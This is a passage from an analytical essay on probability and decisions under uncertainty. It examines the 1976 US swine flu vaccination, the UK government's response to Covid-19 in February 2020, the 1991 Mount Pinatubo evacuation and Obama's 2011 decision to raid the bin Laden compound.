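Neustadt and Fineberg's remedies start with the deadlines. The government had to decide in March whether to order eggs and make the vaccine, but it could have decided later whether to inject people with it. Sencer gained a tactical advantage by joining the two decisions, because the short deadline for the eggs then applied to both. As a result, everyone from Sencer to the president had only two weeks to examine a programme that would not start until the summer at the earliest. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason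 to make a busy president decide twice when Sencer was saying that everybody needed protection by November. But a second decision would have let Ford use whatever he had learned in the meantime.

They also wanted officials to break the problem into parts and argue about each in probabilities. One part was whether the virus would spread, but the plan also assumed that each egg would yield plenty of vaccine, that one dose per person would be enough, that the public would cooperate, and that Congress would not have to pass a law on liability. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is about a third (0.8 to the power of 5). Two of the assumptions that failed in 1976, on children's doses and on liability, account for much of the delay.

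Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that health officials would agree to this. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give a number, and many doctors thought it unprofessional to quantify a judgment that did not rest on laboratory evidence, especially in front of laymen. Committees also had a social reason to avoid detail. A member who expected a mild pandemic and one who thought a severe pandemic was possible but unlikely could both vote for vaccination without starting an argument.

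For officials like these, Neustadt and Fineberg proposed a version of Alexander's question: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" Someone who refuses to say "10 per cent" can still answer it. An adviser might have said in March that if no other outbreak had appeared by September, the government should store the vaccine and wait. That answer includes an observation, a date and an alternative plan, so everyone can see in September whether to switch. It also gives some indication of the adviser's threshold by showing how much reassurance would be enough. Neustadt and Fineberg considered the question the nearest substitute for a probability, with the advantage over a bare number that the answer includes an action.

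Their last remedy was an automatic trigger. Sencer could have had the vaccine made and the clinics prepared, but started vaccinating only after a second outbreak of an agreed size. If he feared that the budget office or an election-year White House would block him later, he could have made the trigger automatic so he would not need to ask again.

Sencer's staff replied that by the time a second outbreak set off the trigger, it would be too late. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and people carrying the virus could cross the country by plane in a day. Leading sceptics in the states later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but that doesn't really answer the staff's argument if flu can spread through a city in two weeks.

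Whether waiting was the better choice depends on the probability of an epidemic, which the committee did not disclose. By Schoenbaum and his colleagues' figures, giving the vaccine would cost about $107 million, which the government would save by waiting if no epidemic came. If one came, the delay would lose some of the $6 billion that a perfect vaccine could save. At a 20 per cent chance of an epidemic, waiting is better only if the delay loses less than about 7 per cent of that benefit, so the staff's fear of air travel would probably have been decisive. At a 2 per cent chance, waiting is better unless the delay loses more than about 87 per cent. These calculations ignore side effects and assume that everybody accepts the vaccine, and correcting either assumption makes waiting more attractive.

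### In defence of the 1976 officials

It would be unfair to call the programme a mistake because no pandemic came, just as an evacuation can be right even if the volcano does not erupt. In 1957 and 1968 the vaccine had reached Americans too late, and in 1976 officials had warning early enough to do better. Neustadt and Fineberg also reject the charge that Ford acted for electoral reasons. They describe the programme as perhaps a qualified success in some respects. It reached twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign, and its monitoring system was good enough to detect the side effect that ended the programme.

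The World Health Organization looked at the same outbreak and recommended waiting. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this policy to its member states' limited ability to produce vaccine, so the recommendation does not show that the WHO judged the odds better.

These points justify making the vaccine. They give less support to the decision to give it to everyone, which officials made in March although they could have waited. A numerical estimate could have been as honest an answer as "unknown", since some of the committee members put numbers on their beliefs for an academic paper within weeks.

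### Whitty's two scenarios

On 28 January 2020 one of Prime Minister Boris Johnson's advisers asked Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, what the plans were for the new virus "under different scenarios". Whitty replied that evening in an email, *Contingency plans for virus* (Whitty, 2020), that only two scenarios were worth planning for. In the first, China would control its outbreak, and other countries would have scattered cases that did not spread. In the second, which he called the reasonable worst case, each infected person would infect two or three others, perhaps 2 per cent would die, and a pandemic could develop within weeks. Britain would then have to use its pandemic flu plan without a vaccine or antiviral drugs.

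Whitty explained that the choice was difficult because either kind of mistake could do harm. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had killed fewer than 1,000 people but, by one World Bank estimate, had cost the global economy $40 billion. Underestimating a pandemic would be worse. He had therefore described the cost of acting and the loss from not acting, but the threshold rule also requires a probability. He called the first scenario "the current situation" but did not say how likely it was to last.

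Whitty briefed Johnson in person on 4 February. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Whitty recalls saying that if the virus became a pandemic, there was "a reasonable chance" of 100,000 to 300,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. He had no way of telling whether Johnson believed him. Unlike the email, this account dates from more than three years after the events.

Whitty's warning was conditional on a pandemic, but he gave no number for the chance of one, and he described the chance of that many deaths, if one occurred, only as "reasonable". Sherman Kent's colleagues had shown how differently people read such phrases. At least one news report later left out the condition. Denison (2023) introduced *'UK was woefully unprepared'* by saying that scientists had warned Johnson that Covid "could cause" 100,000 to 300,000 deaths.

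### The reasonable worst case

Johnson also heard on 4 February that the government's planning figure, known as the reasonable worst case, was higher than Whitty's range. A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that British officials use to decide how much to prepare for. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, did not yet have a reliable one for the coronavirus, so it used the one for pandemic flu, which ran up to 820,000 deaths. It formally agreed figures for the new disease only at the end of February.

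A scenario like this helps planners work out how many hospital beds or mortuary places a country might need. Whitty defends the borrowed figure by arguing that it is better to plan for something too severe and scale down than to be unprepared. But a minister cannot decide whether to spend money or close schools without knowing how likely the worst case is, because that likelihood has to be weighed against the expense and disruption. The worst case is also easy to dismiss. The figure of 820,000 deaths was based on the assumption that nobody would do anything to slow the disease, which Whitty himself calls "wholly improbable". A minister who heard this could reasonably conclude that 820,000 people were not going to die, but still not know whether 100,000 would.

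The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, found that all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus, with very heavy loss of life, but failed to appreciate the danger or act with urgency. It called February 2020 "a lost month".

### What ministers did in February

Officials did keep planning. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired ministerial meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee. At the 5 February meeting, ministers and advisers heard that China might still contain the virus. The next day Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, passed on a much bleaker view from Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Kataeb's *Whatsapp Shows Boris Johnson Told Covid Will 'Sweep World'* quotes Cummings's message that the virus was probably "out of control"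 and would "sweep world". The same article reports that Johnson took a ten-day break later that month without receiving any briefings on the virus.

By 21 February Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the government, was discussing with Whitty whether containment was over. Britain had recorded nine cases and no deaths. Whitty thought it too early to announce that containment had failed, because doing so would affect other countries, but he agreed that Britain needed to plan for what came next. It was sensible to separate the two decisions because they had different deadlines. On 3 March the government published its plan, whose stages were to contain the virus, delay its spread, research it and mitigate its effects.

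In mid-March, Downing Street hurriedly changed strategy. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes one man writing "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad. Johnson ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports the Inquiry's finding that the failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths.

Whitty has said that the government would have treated a terrorist threat of the same size differently. If he is right, the number of possible deaths does not explain why ministers hesitated, and a higher estimate might not have changed their response.

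### In defence of the 2020 advisers

A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asked it to consider whether decisions were reasonable given the knowledge and options available at the time, as well as whether they turned out to be right. By the first test, the advisers have a good defence for some of what went wrong. Travellers from Europe brought the virus to many parts of Britain at once in mid-February, and there were too few tests for anyone to notice. Whitty accepts that the government moved too slowly in March because, he says, it thought the main wave was further away. According to BBC News' *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*, he told an earlier hearing that without fast and reliable data you are "driving in the dark".

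Whitty also considers it reasonable that Johnson worried about overreacting. Nobody had locked down a whole society by law before. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), he argues that a lockdown makes sense only in a fairly narrow range of cases. It would be out of proportion for a mild disease and would probably fail against one that spread several times faster than Covid. He had conceded in writing that the advisers' slowness to think of a lockdown might be "a failure of imagination".

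Cummings puts much more of the blame on the scientists. In a statement quoted by BBC News, he accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history by playing down how wrong the scientists were on most of the big questions in early 2020. The late recognition that lockdown was an option partly supports him. But scientists also told Downing Street in the first week of February that a pandemic might kill 100,000 people and that the virus was probably out of control, and neither warning was wrong.

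The lack of data is a better excuse for the delay in March than for the delay in February. Whitty knew in January that Britain was poorly prepared for a major pandemic. He also thought that any errors in the Chinese figures would understate the danger, and on 4 February SAGE agreed that the figures were probably a significant underestimate. Waiting for better data is harder to justify when the existing data probably understate the danger.

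Britain's experience with testing shows the harm done by waiting. Public Health England, the national health protection agency, developed a test in January but then struggled to expand testing. Whitty points out that South Korea had spent years building its system, and that no country can build one at short notice. This defends the advisers against the criticism that they should have copied South Korea in a month. It also means that testing, like the eggs in 1976, had the longest lead time of any part of the response and so the earliest deadline. Ministers could have paid for a rapid expansion in early February without deciding anything about lockdown, though some of the money might have been wasted if China had contained the virus.

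### Why one government acted and the other waited

Neither government had decided in advance how likely a pandemic had to be before it would take each step. In Washington, politicians feared being blamed for having a vaccine and not using it. In London, Johnson feared the economic damage from a false alarm, and the flu plan didn't specify how high the risk of a pandemic had to be to outweigh that damage. Without set thresholds, each government could act on its greater fear, so the same omission had different effects in the two countries.

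A number alone would not have fixed this in Britain, because nobody had agreed that a given expected death toll should lead to spending on tests. Cummings's message of 6 February said "probably", which in Kent's table means about 75 per cent. Applied to the lower end of Whitty's range, 100,000 deaths, that gives an expected toll of 75,000, more than nine times the 8,000 that Whitty said flu killed in a normal year. Even a 10 per cent chance would have given 10,000. Either figure would have justified spending a good deal on tests.

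Ford would still have ordered the vaccine in 1976 if he had been given a probability estimate, since his health secretary would have considered 2 per cent as good a reason to act as 20. But an estimate might have changed what happened next. If Ford had known that most of the committee put the chance at 20 per cent or less, he would have had a reason to ask Alexander's question himself and, after a summer without swine flu, grounds to leave the vaccine in storage.

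## The eruption of Mount Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions broke out near its summit on 2 April 1991. About 20,000 indigenous Aeta people lived on and around the mountain, nearly a million other Filipinos lived in the lowlands below, and the United States had two large military bases nearby. On 15 June, after tens of thousands of people had left, the volcano produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century. *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021), by Chris Newhall, who led the American scientists there, puts the deaths at about 400. Most of the dead were killed when roofs collapsed under wet ash.

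Officials at Pinatubo had a numbered danger scale a month before the eruption and could tie evacuation plans to its levels. By contrast, nobody had decided before the pandemic warnings of 1976 and 2020 which evidence should lead to which action.

### From steam explosions to a forecast

PHIVOLCS, the Philippine volcano agency, had no instruments on Pinatubo when the explosions began. It could not tell whether rising magma had caused them, but it recommended evacuating everyone within 10 km of the summit. About 5,000 Aetas moved into camps. Three scientists from the US Geological Survey (USGS) arrived on 23 April to help. Punongbayan and colleagues describe what the joint team did next.

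The scientists first had to find out whether magma was causing the earthquakes. An ordinary fault or hot groundwater could also have caused them, and neither would have been very alarming. Magma gives off large amounts of sulphur dioxide, so on 13 May the team measured the gas from an Air Force helicopter and found emissions of about 500 tonnes a day. This ruled out a fault and made groundwater unlikely. Emissions then rose tenfold in two weeks. On 19 May, an overseas colleague who had analysed only the early earthquake records faxed that the swarm "itself is not very dangerous". The team set his advice aside because it also had the gas readings.

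At the end of May the emissions suddenly dropped, which could have meant that the magma had stalled and an eruption was less likely. Newhall writes that the team was puzzled but guessed that the top of the rising magma had sealed itself. The earthquakes and the ash in the steam plume were both increasing, which fitted that guess. Volcanologists now treat such a drop as a warning sign.

Meanwhile, geologists were dating charcoal from old deposits. Five new dates suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years, and every past eruption the geologists could identify had been large. So during May they told officials that they did not know whether the volcano would erupt, but that if it did, the eruption would almost certainly be large. They were not confident that an eruption was coming soon until 6 June, six days before the first major explosions.

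### The probability tree of 17 May

The diagram that the team showed to civil defence and Clark Air Base on 17 May was a probability tree, a chain of conditional estimates leading to a feared outcome. It dealt with one danger, pyroclastic flows down the volcano's east side within a year. Its path to disaster went through five questions:

1. Is rising magma causing the unrest?
2. If so, will the magma erupt?
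3. If it erupts, will the eruption be large?
4. If it is large, will the flows go east as well as north and west?
5. If they go east, will they reach populated areas?

The scientists based their percentages on the current unrest and their experience of other volcanoes. *Short-term volcanic hazard assessment through Bayesian inference* (Sobradelo and Martí, 2015) gives the 17 May estimate as about a 1 per cent chance that a flow would reach populated areas 15 km from the summit within a year. The revised estimate on 10 June was about 8 per cent. Two members of the team later remembered the May figure differently, as a 3 per cent chance of flows reaching Clark and killing thousands. They also recalled warning officials that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

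Errors of this size are easy to make because the branch probabilities are multiplied together. A team that slightly underestimates each one can end up with an answer several times too low. If all five branches had a probability of 40 per cent, for example, the final answer would be about 1 per cent (0.4 to the power of 5). At 50 per cent each it would be about 3 per cent, and at 60 per cent each about 8 per cent.

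The tree is useful because it shows where people disagree. The colleague who sent the fax was in effect disputing the first branch, which the gas readings could settle. Someone who doubted that flows would cross the high ground to the east was disputing the fourth, which only fieldwork could help resolve. If they had just given different estimates of the danger to Clark, nobody would have known which evidence to look for.

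### Five alert levels

The team doubted that it could predict an eruption precisely enough for officials to plan around, so on 13 May it published a scale of alert levels in order of increasing danger. For each level, the scale listed the signs required and what might follow. Level 4, for example, required intense unrest, such as continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes.

| Level | Meaning | Date raised | Evacuation radius |
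| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Some unrest, no eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption | – |
| 2 | Magma probably rising, could eventually erupt | 13 May | 10 km |
| 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks if unrest keeps increasing | 5 June | 10 km |
| 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | 20 km on the west side |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | 9 June | 20 km on all sides, then 30 km on 14 June and 40 km on 15 June |

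The evacuation zones were circles, although the team's hazard map showed that the flows would follow valleys. The regional civil defence director wanted a zone that anyone could draw with a pencil on a string. Circles were also easy to enlarge as the eruption grew. But some people had to leave safe ground, which used up transport that others needed more.

Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could change the alert level, which prevented scientists on different sides of the mountain from announcing different levels. Unrest often subsides just before an eruption, so the alert had to stay at Level 4 for a week after activity fell to Level 3.

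Many people misunderstood the wording of the alert levels. "Possible within 2 weeks" meant the team could no longer rule out an eruption in that time, but many thought it meant an eruption would come in exactly two weeks. One military commander took Level 4 to mean that he had 24 hours to evacuate Clark. When no explosion had come a day after the team declared Level 4, journalists complained that the prediction was wrong. The team later replaced the fixed periods with "days to weeks" and "hours to days".

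### The evacuation of Clark Air Base

By late May, Air Force officers could see from the hazard map that Clark lay at the edge of the area that flows might reach. Newhall and a colleague also had to persuade the officers' superiors. They showed commanders of the US Pacific Forces in Hawaii a video of volcanic disasters to get approval for an evacuation if Clark needed one.

The increases to Levels 3 and 4 made the officers speed up their planning, and they moved hospital patients out early. On 9 June observers west of the volcano reported a pyroclastic flow, and Punongbayan declared Level 5. The next day 14,500 Americans left Clark for the naval station at Subic Bay, and only a small security force and some Filipino personnel stayed. The United States was negotiating with the Philippines over its leases on the bases, and Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 9, 1991* describes how Newhall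 was aware of what the American military might lose by leaving. The mayor of the neighbouring city said the Americans were "overreacting". Large explosions began on 12 June.

The report that led to Level 5 was false. The observers had seen a cloud of ash hugging the ground, and some of the scientists thought at the time that Punongbayan had acted too soon. A false report of new lava had also contributed to the decision to declare Level 3. Both errors were on the side of caution, and the second gave people several more days to leave. By the time Clark was evacuated, about 25,000 others had left the slopes.

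### What persuaded the officials

The alert levels and the hazard map probably contributed most to the evacuation of Clark. Punongbayan and colleagues write that most of the evacuations resulted from the alert levels, the map and the distances PHIVOLCS recommended. *Fire and Mud*, the American and Philippine scientists' joint volume on the eruption, calls the map and the alert scheme "the primary warnings to public officials".

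The tree may have mattered earlier. The two scientists who remembered a 3 per cent estimate also remembered Air Force officers recognising at once that such a risk was unacceptable. That would help explain why the officers took planning seriously, although they were already starting to plan around the alert levels. They still kept their people on the base for another 24 days. The team revised the estimate to 8 per cent in June, when the evacuation was already under way, so the revision cannot have been the reason for leaving.

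What people could see mattered less at Clark than elsewhere. The lava that reached the surface on 7 June was visible only from a helicopter. On 10 June the scientists moved their own observatory 5 km further from the volcano, and Newhall says in *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath* that this convinced Air Force officials. The evacuation took place the same day, so the move can at most have helped settle a decision that officials were already close to making.

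Many residents needed to see an eruption to recognise the danger. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports that 29 per cent of 234 people surveyed afterwards had learned of the danger only from the explosions of 12 June. What people observed could also be a reason to stay. On the evening of 15 June, the 40 km evacuation zone included Olongapo, a city the scientists had previously judged safe. Its mayor asked geologists for advice, noticed that the earthquakes and falling ash were easing, and kept people where they were. Punongbayan and colleagues think he was right, because moving the city would itself have been dangerous.

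### The evacuation of Guadeloupe, 1976

Fifteen years earlier, authorities on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe had evacuated tens of thousands of people from around another volcano, La Soufrière, for months, but the feared eruption never came. The crisis contributed to a long argument among volcanologists about what a lack of sulphur dioxide means. In April 1980, Haroun Tazieff, a leading figure in the Guadeloupe dispute, concluded from low readings that Mount St Helens, in the United States, would not have a serious eruption, but it had one six weeks later.

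After Guadeloupe, many volcanologists were afraid of false alarms, and the Pinatubo team began with the same fear. Their fear eased when a nun who worked with the Aetas told them that her people would happily accept a warning that came too early and worried more about one that came too late. Looking back, Punongbayan and colleagues think they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up preparations.

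At large volcanoes with silica-rich magma, only one or two episodes of unrest in ten lead to an eruption of magma. False alarms are therefore expected, and the quiet ending at Guadeloupe does not show that the evacuation was a mistake. Judging the decision requires the probability of an eruption as it looked in 1976. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* reports that Hincks and colleagues tried to reconstruct this probability in 2014 with a statistical model that combined all the monitoring data. Such a figure may help to assess the decision, though officials did not have it in 1976.

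### How likely must an eruption be?

Volcanologists later tried to set the probability at which an evacuation becomes worthwhile. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, a paper on Vesuvius, proposed combining eruption forecasts with cost-benefit analysis, using explicit rules that others could test. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, Woo (2008) expressed the benefit as the share of evacuees whose lives the evacuation would save. A larger share lowers the threshold. Marzocchi and Woo put the threshold near Vesuvius as high as 10 per cent because they expected evacuation to save only one person in ten there.

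The same method gives a rough threshold for Pinatubo. In the Vesuvius figures, moving one person for three months costs about a hundredth of the value placed on a life. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 60,000 people fled Pinatubo and that more than 20,000 of them, about one in three, escaped certain death. Dividing one hundredth by one third gives a threshold of 3 per cent. The cost figure comes from Italy and the share of lives saved is known only in hindsight, but the conclusion would hold even if the threshold were considerably higher. On 10 June the scientists privately rated the chance of a large eruption with flows to the northwest as "high", which means more than 3 per cent on even the loosest reading.

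The decision whether to evacuate Clark was closer in May. A flow that reached the base would have killed nearly everyone there, so the threshold for evacuating was about 1 per cent. The May estimate of 1 or 3 per cent covered a whole year, and the chance within any three months was presumably smaller. Waiting made sense if the instruments were likely to give a clearer warning in time. Richard Hoblitt, one of the American scientists, doubted that they would. On 2 June he objected that the alert levels made no allowance for a sudden eruption with little more warning than Pinatubo had already given. If he was right, the commanders were taking a larger risk by waiting than the alert levels implied.

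### Did the eruption show that the odds were good?

Pinatubo is arguably very weak evidence about whether the scientists' probabilities were accurate, because a single eruption is compatible with almost any estimate. Adding Guadeloupe, where no major eruption followed, hardly helps. If each volcano had a 10 per cent chance of a major eruption, the chance of exactly one erupting would be 18 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be 50 per cent. The record of these two crises favours the higher estimate by less than three to one, and people are more likely to tell the story of an evacuation that saved lives.

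Newhall's own account strengthens the objection. He thinks the magma could have stalled at any time up to the end of May. The hazard map very closely matched the area the flows covered, but this was partly luck. After the eruption, geologists found that some of Pinatubo's prehistoric eruptions had been several times larger than the one the team had based its "worst case" on. A repeat of one of those might have killed several hundred thousand people, many of them outside the evacuation zones.

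The officials only needed to know whether the danger was above a threshold of a few per cent, and by 10 June several independent signs suggested that it was far above that. The team also made more than one prediction. After the first large explosions, it kept warning that the biggest eruption was still to come.

This is a good defence of the evacuation, but it doesn't show that 8 per cent was a better estimate than 4 or 30. Showing that would require a record of the probabilities scientists gave in many crises, including those in which nothing happened. The USGS programme that sent the team to Pinatubo still uses probability trees, so such a record could exist if the programme keeps every tree and later compares it with what the volcano did.

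## The search for Osama bin Laden, 2011

In the spring of 2011 President Barack Obama's advisers told him how likely they thought it was that Osama bin Laden was in a house in a walled compound in Abbottabad, a Pakistani city near the country's main military academy. Bin Laden's organisation, al-Qaeda, had killed about 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. If Obama ordered a raid, American commandos might break into a stranger's home in an allied country, and Pakistani troops might surround them. On 1 May a team of Navy SEALs flew in from Afghanistan, found bin Laden and killed him.

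Kennedy and Ford had few numerical estimates, but Obama had several that disagreed. His handling of them is the best-documented case of a president dealing with conflicting estimates.

### The evidence and the estimates

The CIA found the compound in 2010 by following a courier who had once worked for bin Laden. In CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*, Morell, then the agency's deputy director, lists what made the compound suspicious. The walls were 12 to 18 feet high. The residents had no telephone or internet connection and burned their rubbish. A family that never went out also lived there, and its make-up matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's family. But the agency had no photograph of him there and no source inside.

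Late in 2010 the analysts told Obama there was a "high probability" that the courier was sheltering bin Laden. By March 2011 he was hearing numerical estimates, which Friedman and Zeckhauser take mainly from a book by the journalist Mark Bowden.

| Who | Chance that bin Laden was there |
| --- | --- |
| The CIA's lead analyst on the search | 95% |
| Most of those at the meeting | about 80% |
| Morell | 60% |
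| The most doubtful | 40% or 30% |
| Obama | 50% |

The middle of this range is better documented than the ends. Gorman and Entous reported two days after the raid, in *U.S. Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid* (2011), that some CIA analysts had said 60 per cent and others 80. Accounts differ on the lowest figure. Bowden himself put it at 20 per cent in an NPR interview, *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012).

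Morell thought the estimates differed because people had different experiences, since they had all seen the same intelligence. He had worked on the mistaken finding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he considered the evidence for those weapons much stronger than the evidence that bin Laden was in the compound. Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012) quotes a passage by Bowden in which Morell says that even a human source who placed bin Laden there would not have raised his estimate above 60 per cent. He was already at 60, and such a source should have raised anyone's estimate, so he probably meant that after Iraq he would not let himself go higher.

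Obama found the discussion confusing. He complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and told the room that the question was a coin flip. *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014) dates his fifty-fifty estimate to the last full meeting, on 28 April, while Bowden told NPR that Obama had settled on it fairly early. In both accounts, he gave the estimate before he made his decision. In a television interview recorded on 4 May, he put the odds at 55/45 (The American Presidency Project, *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"*, 2011), so his estimate changed within three days of the raid. Five percentage points would not have altered the decision, but the change suggests that he did not consider the figure exact.

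### Making one number out of several

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have given him a single number. Their two-urn argument, described earlier, implies that an adviser who finds 40 and 80 per cent equally plausible should say 60. Acting on 50 would mean treating 40 as more credible than 80, even though the adviser finds them equally plausible.

One estimate often deserves more weight than another. The courier had said on the telephone that he was with the same people as before. The chance that bin Laden was in the compound might be 80 per cent if the courier meant al-Qaeda, and 40 per cent if the analysts had misunderstood him. An analyst who thinks the first reading is twice as likely should imagine three urns of 100 marbles, two with 80 red marbles and one with 40. Of the 300 marbles, 200 are red, so the combined estimate is 67 per cent.

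Friedman and Zeckhauser apply the same method to a group's estimates. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent is 69 per cent, well above Obama's estimate of 50 per cent. They suspect that he gave the low estimates too much weight, or that he fell back on fifty-fifty, as people tend to do when a question is complicated.

The 69 is rough because it counts each figure once, however many people gave it, so Morell alone weighs as much as everyone who said 80. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the lead analyst, who gave the highest estimate, may have been too attached to his own case or may have gone high to push Obama into acting. They would discount the lowest estimate because it came from a "red team", a group told to be sceptical.

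Morell remembers the red team differently. He told CBS News that the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre picked four analysts he respected, showed them the intelligence and asked what they thought. They said bin Laden was probably there, but they were less confident than the people working on the case. If Morell is right, theirs was a fresh opinion and deserves full weight. According to Hickok, however, the final red team started work on 25 April and produced estimates of 40 to 60 per cent, so the estimates in the 30s and 40s that Obama heard in March may have come from someone else.

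These problems affect the answer more than the method. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts should judge whose estimate is worth more, because a president often barely knows the people giving the numbers. They suggest appointing one person to weigh the estimates but not analyse the intelligence.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In one of their examples, two analysts both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. The average is 35, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two facts are independent signs of an attack, the arms imports multiply the odds by about 8 and the exercises by about 13. Together they raise the odds from 1 to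 19 to roughly 5.4 to 1, or 84 per cent. In the Abbottabad case, the advisers had the same intelligence, so averaging their estimates was reasonable.

An estimate of 69 per cent would not have changed the outcome. Obama ordered the raid believing the odds that bin Laden was in the compound were about even, so a higher estimate would only have strengthened the case for it.

### What another month could have taught

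To decide whether to act now or wait, a president needs more than a single probability. He also needs to know the estimate's responsiveness, meaning how much it is likely to change as new evidence comes in. Friedman and Zeckhauser invent three reports that Obama might have received in April 2011, all of which put the current chance at 70 per cent.

| Report | What analysts might believe a month later |
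| --- | --- |
| Nothing new is coming | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Small shifts are likely | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or zero (one in twenty) |
| An answer may be coming | 100% (35 chances in 100), still 70% (50 in 100) or zero (15 in 100) |

In every row the possible future estimates must average 70 per cent, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. The rows differ in how much Obama would gain by waiting.

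Suppose Obama valued finding bin Laden at 100 and raiding the wrong house at minus 100. He should then raid whenever the chance that bin Laden is there exceeds 50 per cent. At 70 per cent, raiding at once is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. If nothing new is coming, waiting is also worth 40, since he would raid at 60 per cent just as he would at 80. If small shifts are likely, waiting is worth 45, because he might call off a mistaken raid after bad news. If an answer may be coming, waiting is worth 55.

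A leak could cause bin Laden to leave and make the raid worthless. If new intelligence may settle whether he is in the compound, waiting is better as long as the chance of losing him is below about 27 per cent. If new intelligence is likely to shift the estimate only slightly, the limit is about 11 per cent. If no new intelligence is coming, any risk of a leak is a reason to raid now.

The evidence from 2011 points to the last of these situations. In January the lead analyst told Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, that the intelligence would not get any better. The agency had come up with 38 ways to learn more, but Gorman and Entous report that only a few were viable, and that closer spying risked alerting the people in the compound. Panetta favoured a raid, so he had a reason to say, as he repeatedly did, that the CIA had learned nearly all it could. But Morell, who was more doubtful that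 bin Laden was there, agrees that the push for near-certainty failed.

Some advisers still wanted to wait another month or two. In CNN's *We Got Him* (2016), Obama says he worried about what might be beneath the compound and that bin Laden might slip out, since the Americans could not watch the compound around the clock. By late April his officials also feared that the plan would leak.

Waiting earlier in the spring had also given Obama a much better idea of whether a raid would work, though it did little to change the odds that bin Laden was in the compound. In late March, Obama asked Vice Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the special operations forces, whether his men could carry out a raid. McRaven said he didn't know and asked for three weeks to rehearse. A president deciding whether to wait needs to consider both the odds that the target is there and the chance that the raid will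 succeed, but Friedman and Zeckhauser's three reports cover only the first.

### Did "fifty-fifty" mean 0.5?

The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue in Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama was acknowledging he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. They deny that he was stating a probability, citing his complaint about disguised uncertainty, and say that Friedman and Zeckhauser misread him.

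Obama's words in the meeting are consistent with this. He said that he could not assume "any greater certainty than that", which sounds more like an upper limit than an estimate. But he later spoke as if he had meant the odds literally. Hickok quotes a 2011 documentary in which Obama says he thought it was "just 50-50" that bin Laden was there, but that the raid was still worth a try. He told CNN that the odds were "probably 50/50" and that a president is "always working with probabilities". He was speaking from memory and knew how the raid had ended, but he is still the best witness to what he meant.

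The two readings also predict different behaviour. If Obama was using a probability, he would not have ordered the raid had the estimate been low enough. If he was choosing without one, he would have looked for a plan he could defend whether or not bin Laden was in the house, and the exact estimate would hardly have mattered.

Much of what Obama did fits Kay and King's account. He made the raid a covert CIA operation so that the government could deny it if the house was the wrong one and the SEALs got away unnoticed. He also had McRaven add forces so that the team could fight its way out. McRaven put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60 per cent or more, but told CBS News that whether he was there was "fairly immaterial" to the planning, because the SEALs would come home if they didn't find him.

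Someone using a probability would have taken the same precautions. If G is the gain from finding bin Laden and L the loss from raiding the wrong house, the raid is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which gives:

raid when p > L/(G + L)

When L equals G, the threshold is one half. Precautions that halve L lower the threshold to one third. Obama's efforts to limit the damage therefore made the raid easier to justify when the odds were uncertain.

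Kay and King's reading has more trouble explaining why a much weaker lead would not have been enough. McRaven recalls once sending a helicopter 14,200 feet up into the Afghan mountains because somebody had reported bin Laden there. A thin report justified that flight because a wasted trip would do little harm. Before sending troops into Pakistan, Obama wanted months of further intelligence, and he told CNN that if the man was not bin Laden, the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. A person who demands better evidence when a mistake would do more harm is using a probability, even if only a vague one. Kay and King are probably right that Obama did not calculate with a probability of 0.5, but that doesn't mean he chose without any sense of the odds.

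### Which options the odds affected

On 14 March, Obama's advisers presented four options: bombing the compound, a drone strike, a helicopter raid and a joint operation with Pakistan. He soon dropped the joint operation because his advisers did not trust the Pakistanis, a reason that did not depend on how likely bin Laden was to be in the compound.

Bombing the compound was an early favourite because it put no American troops at risk. But it could have killed everyone inside, as well as neighbours, without leaving proof of who had died. Bombing looked worse the less certain Obama was that bin Laden was there.

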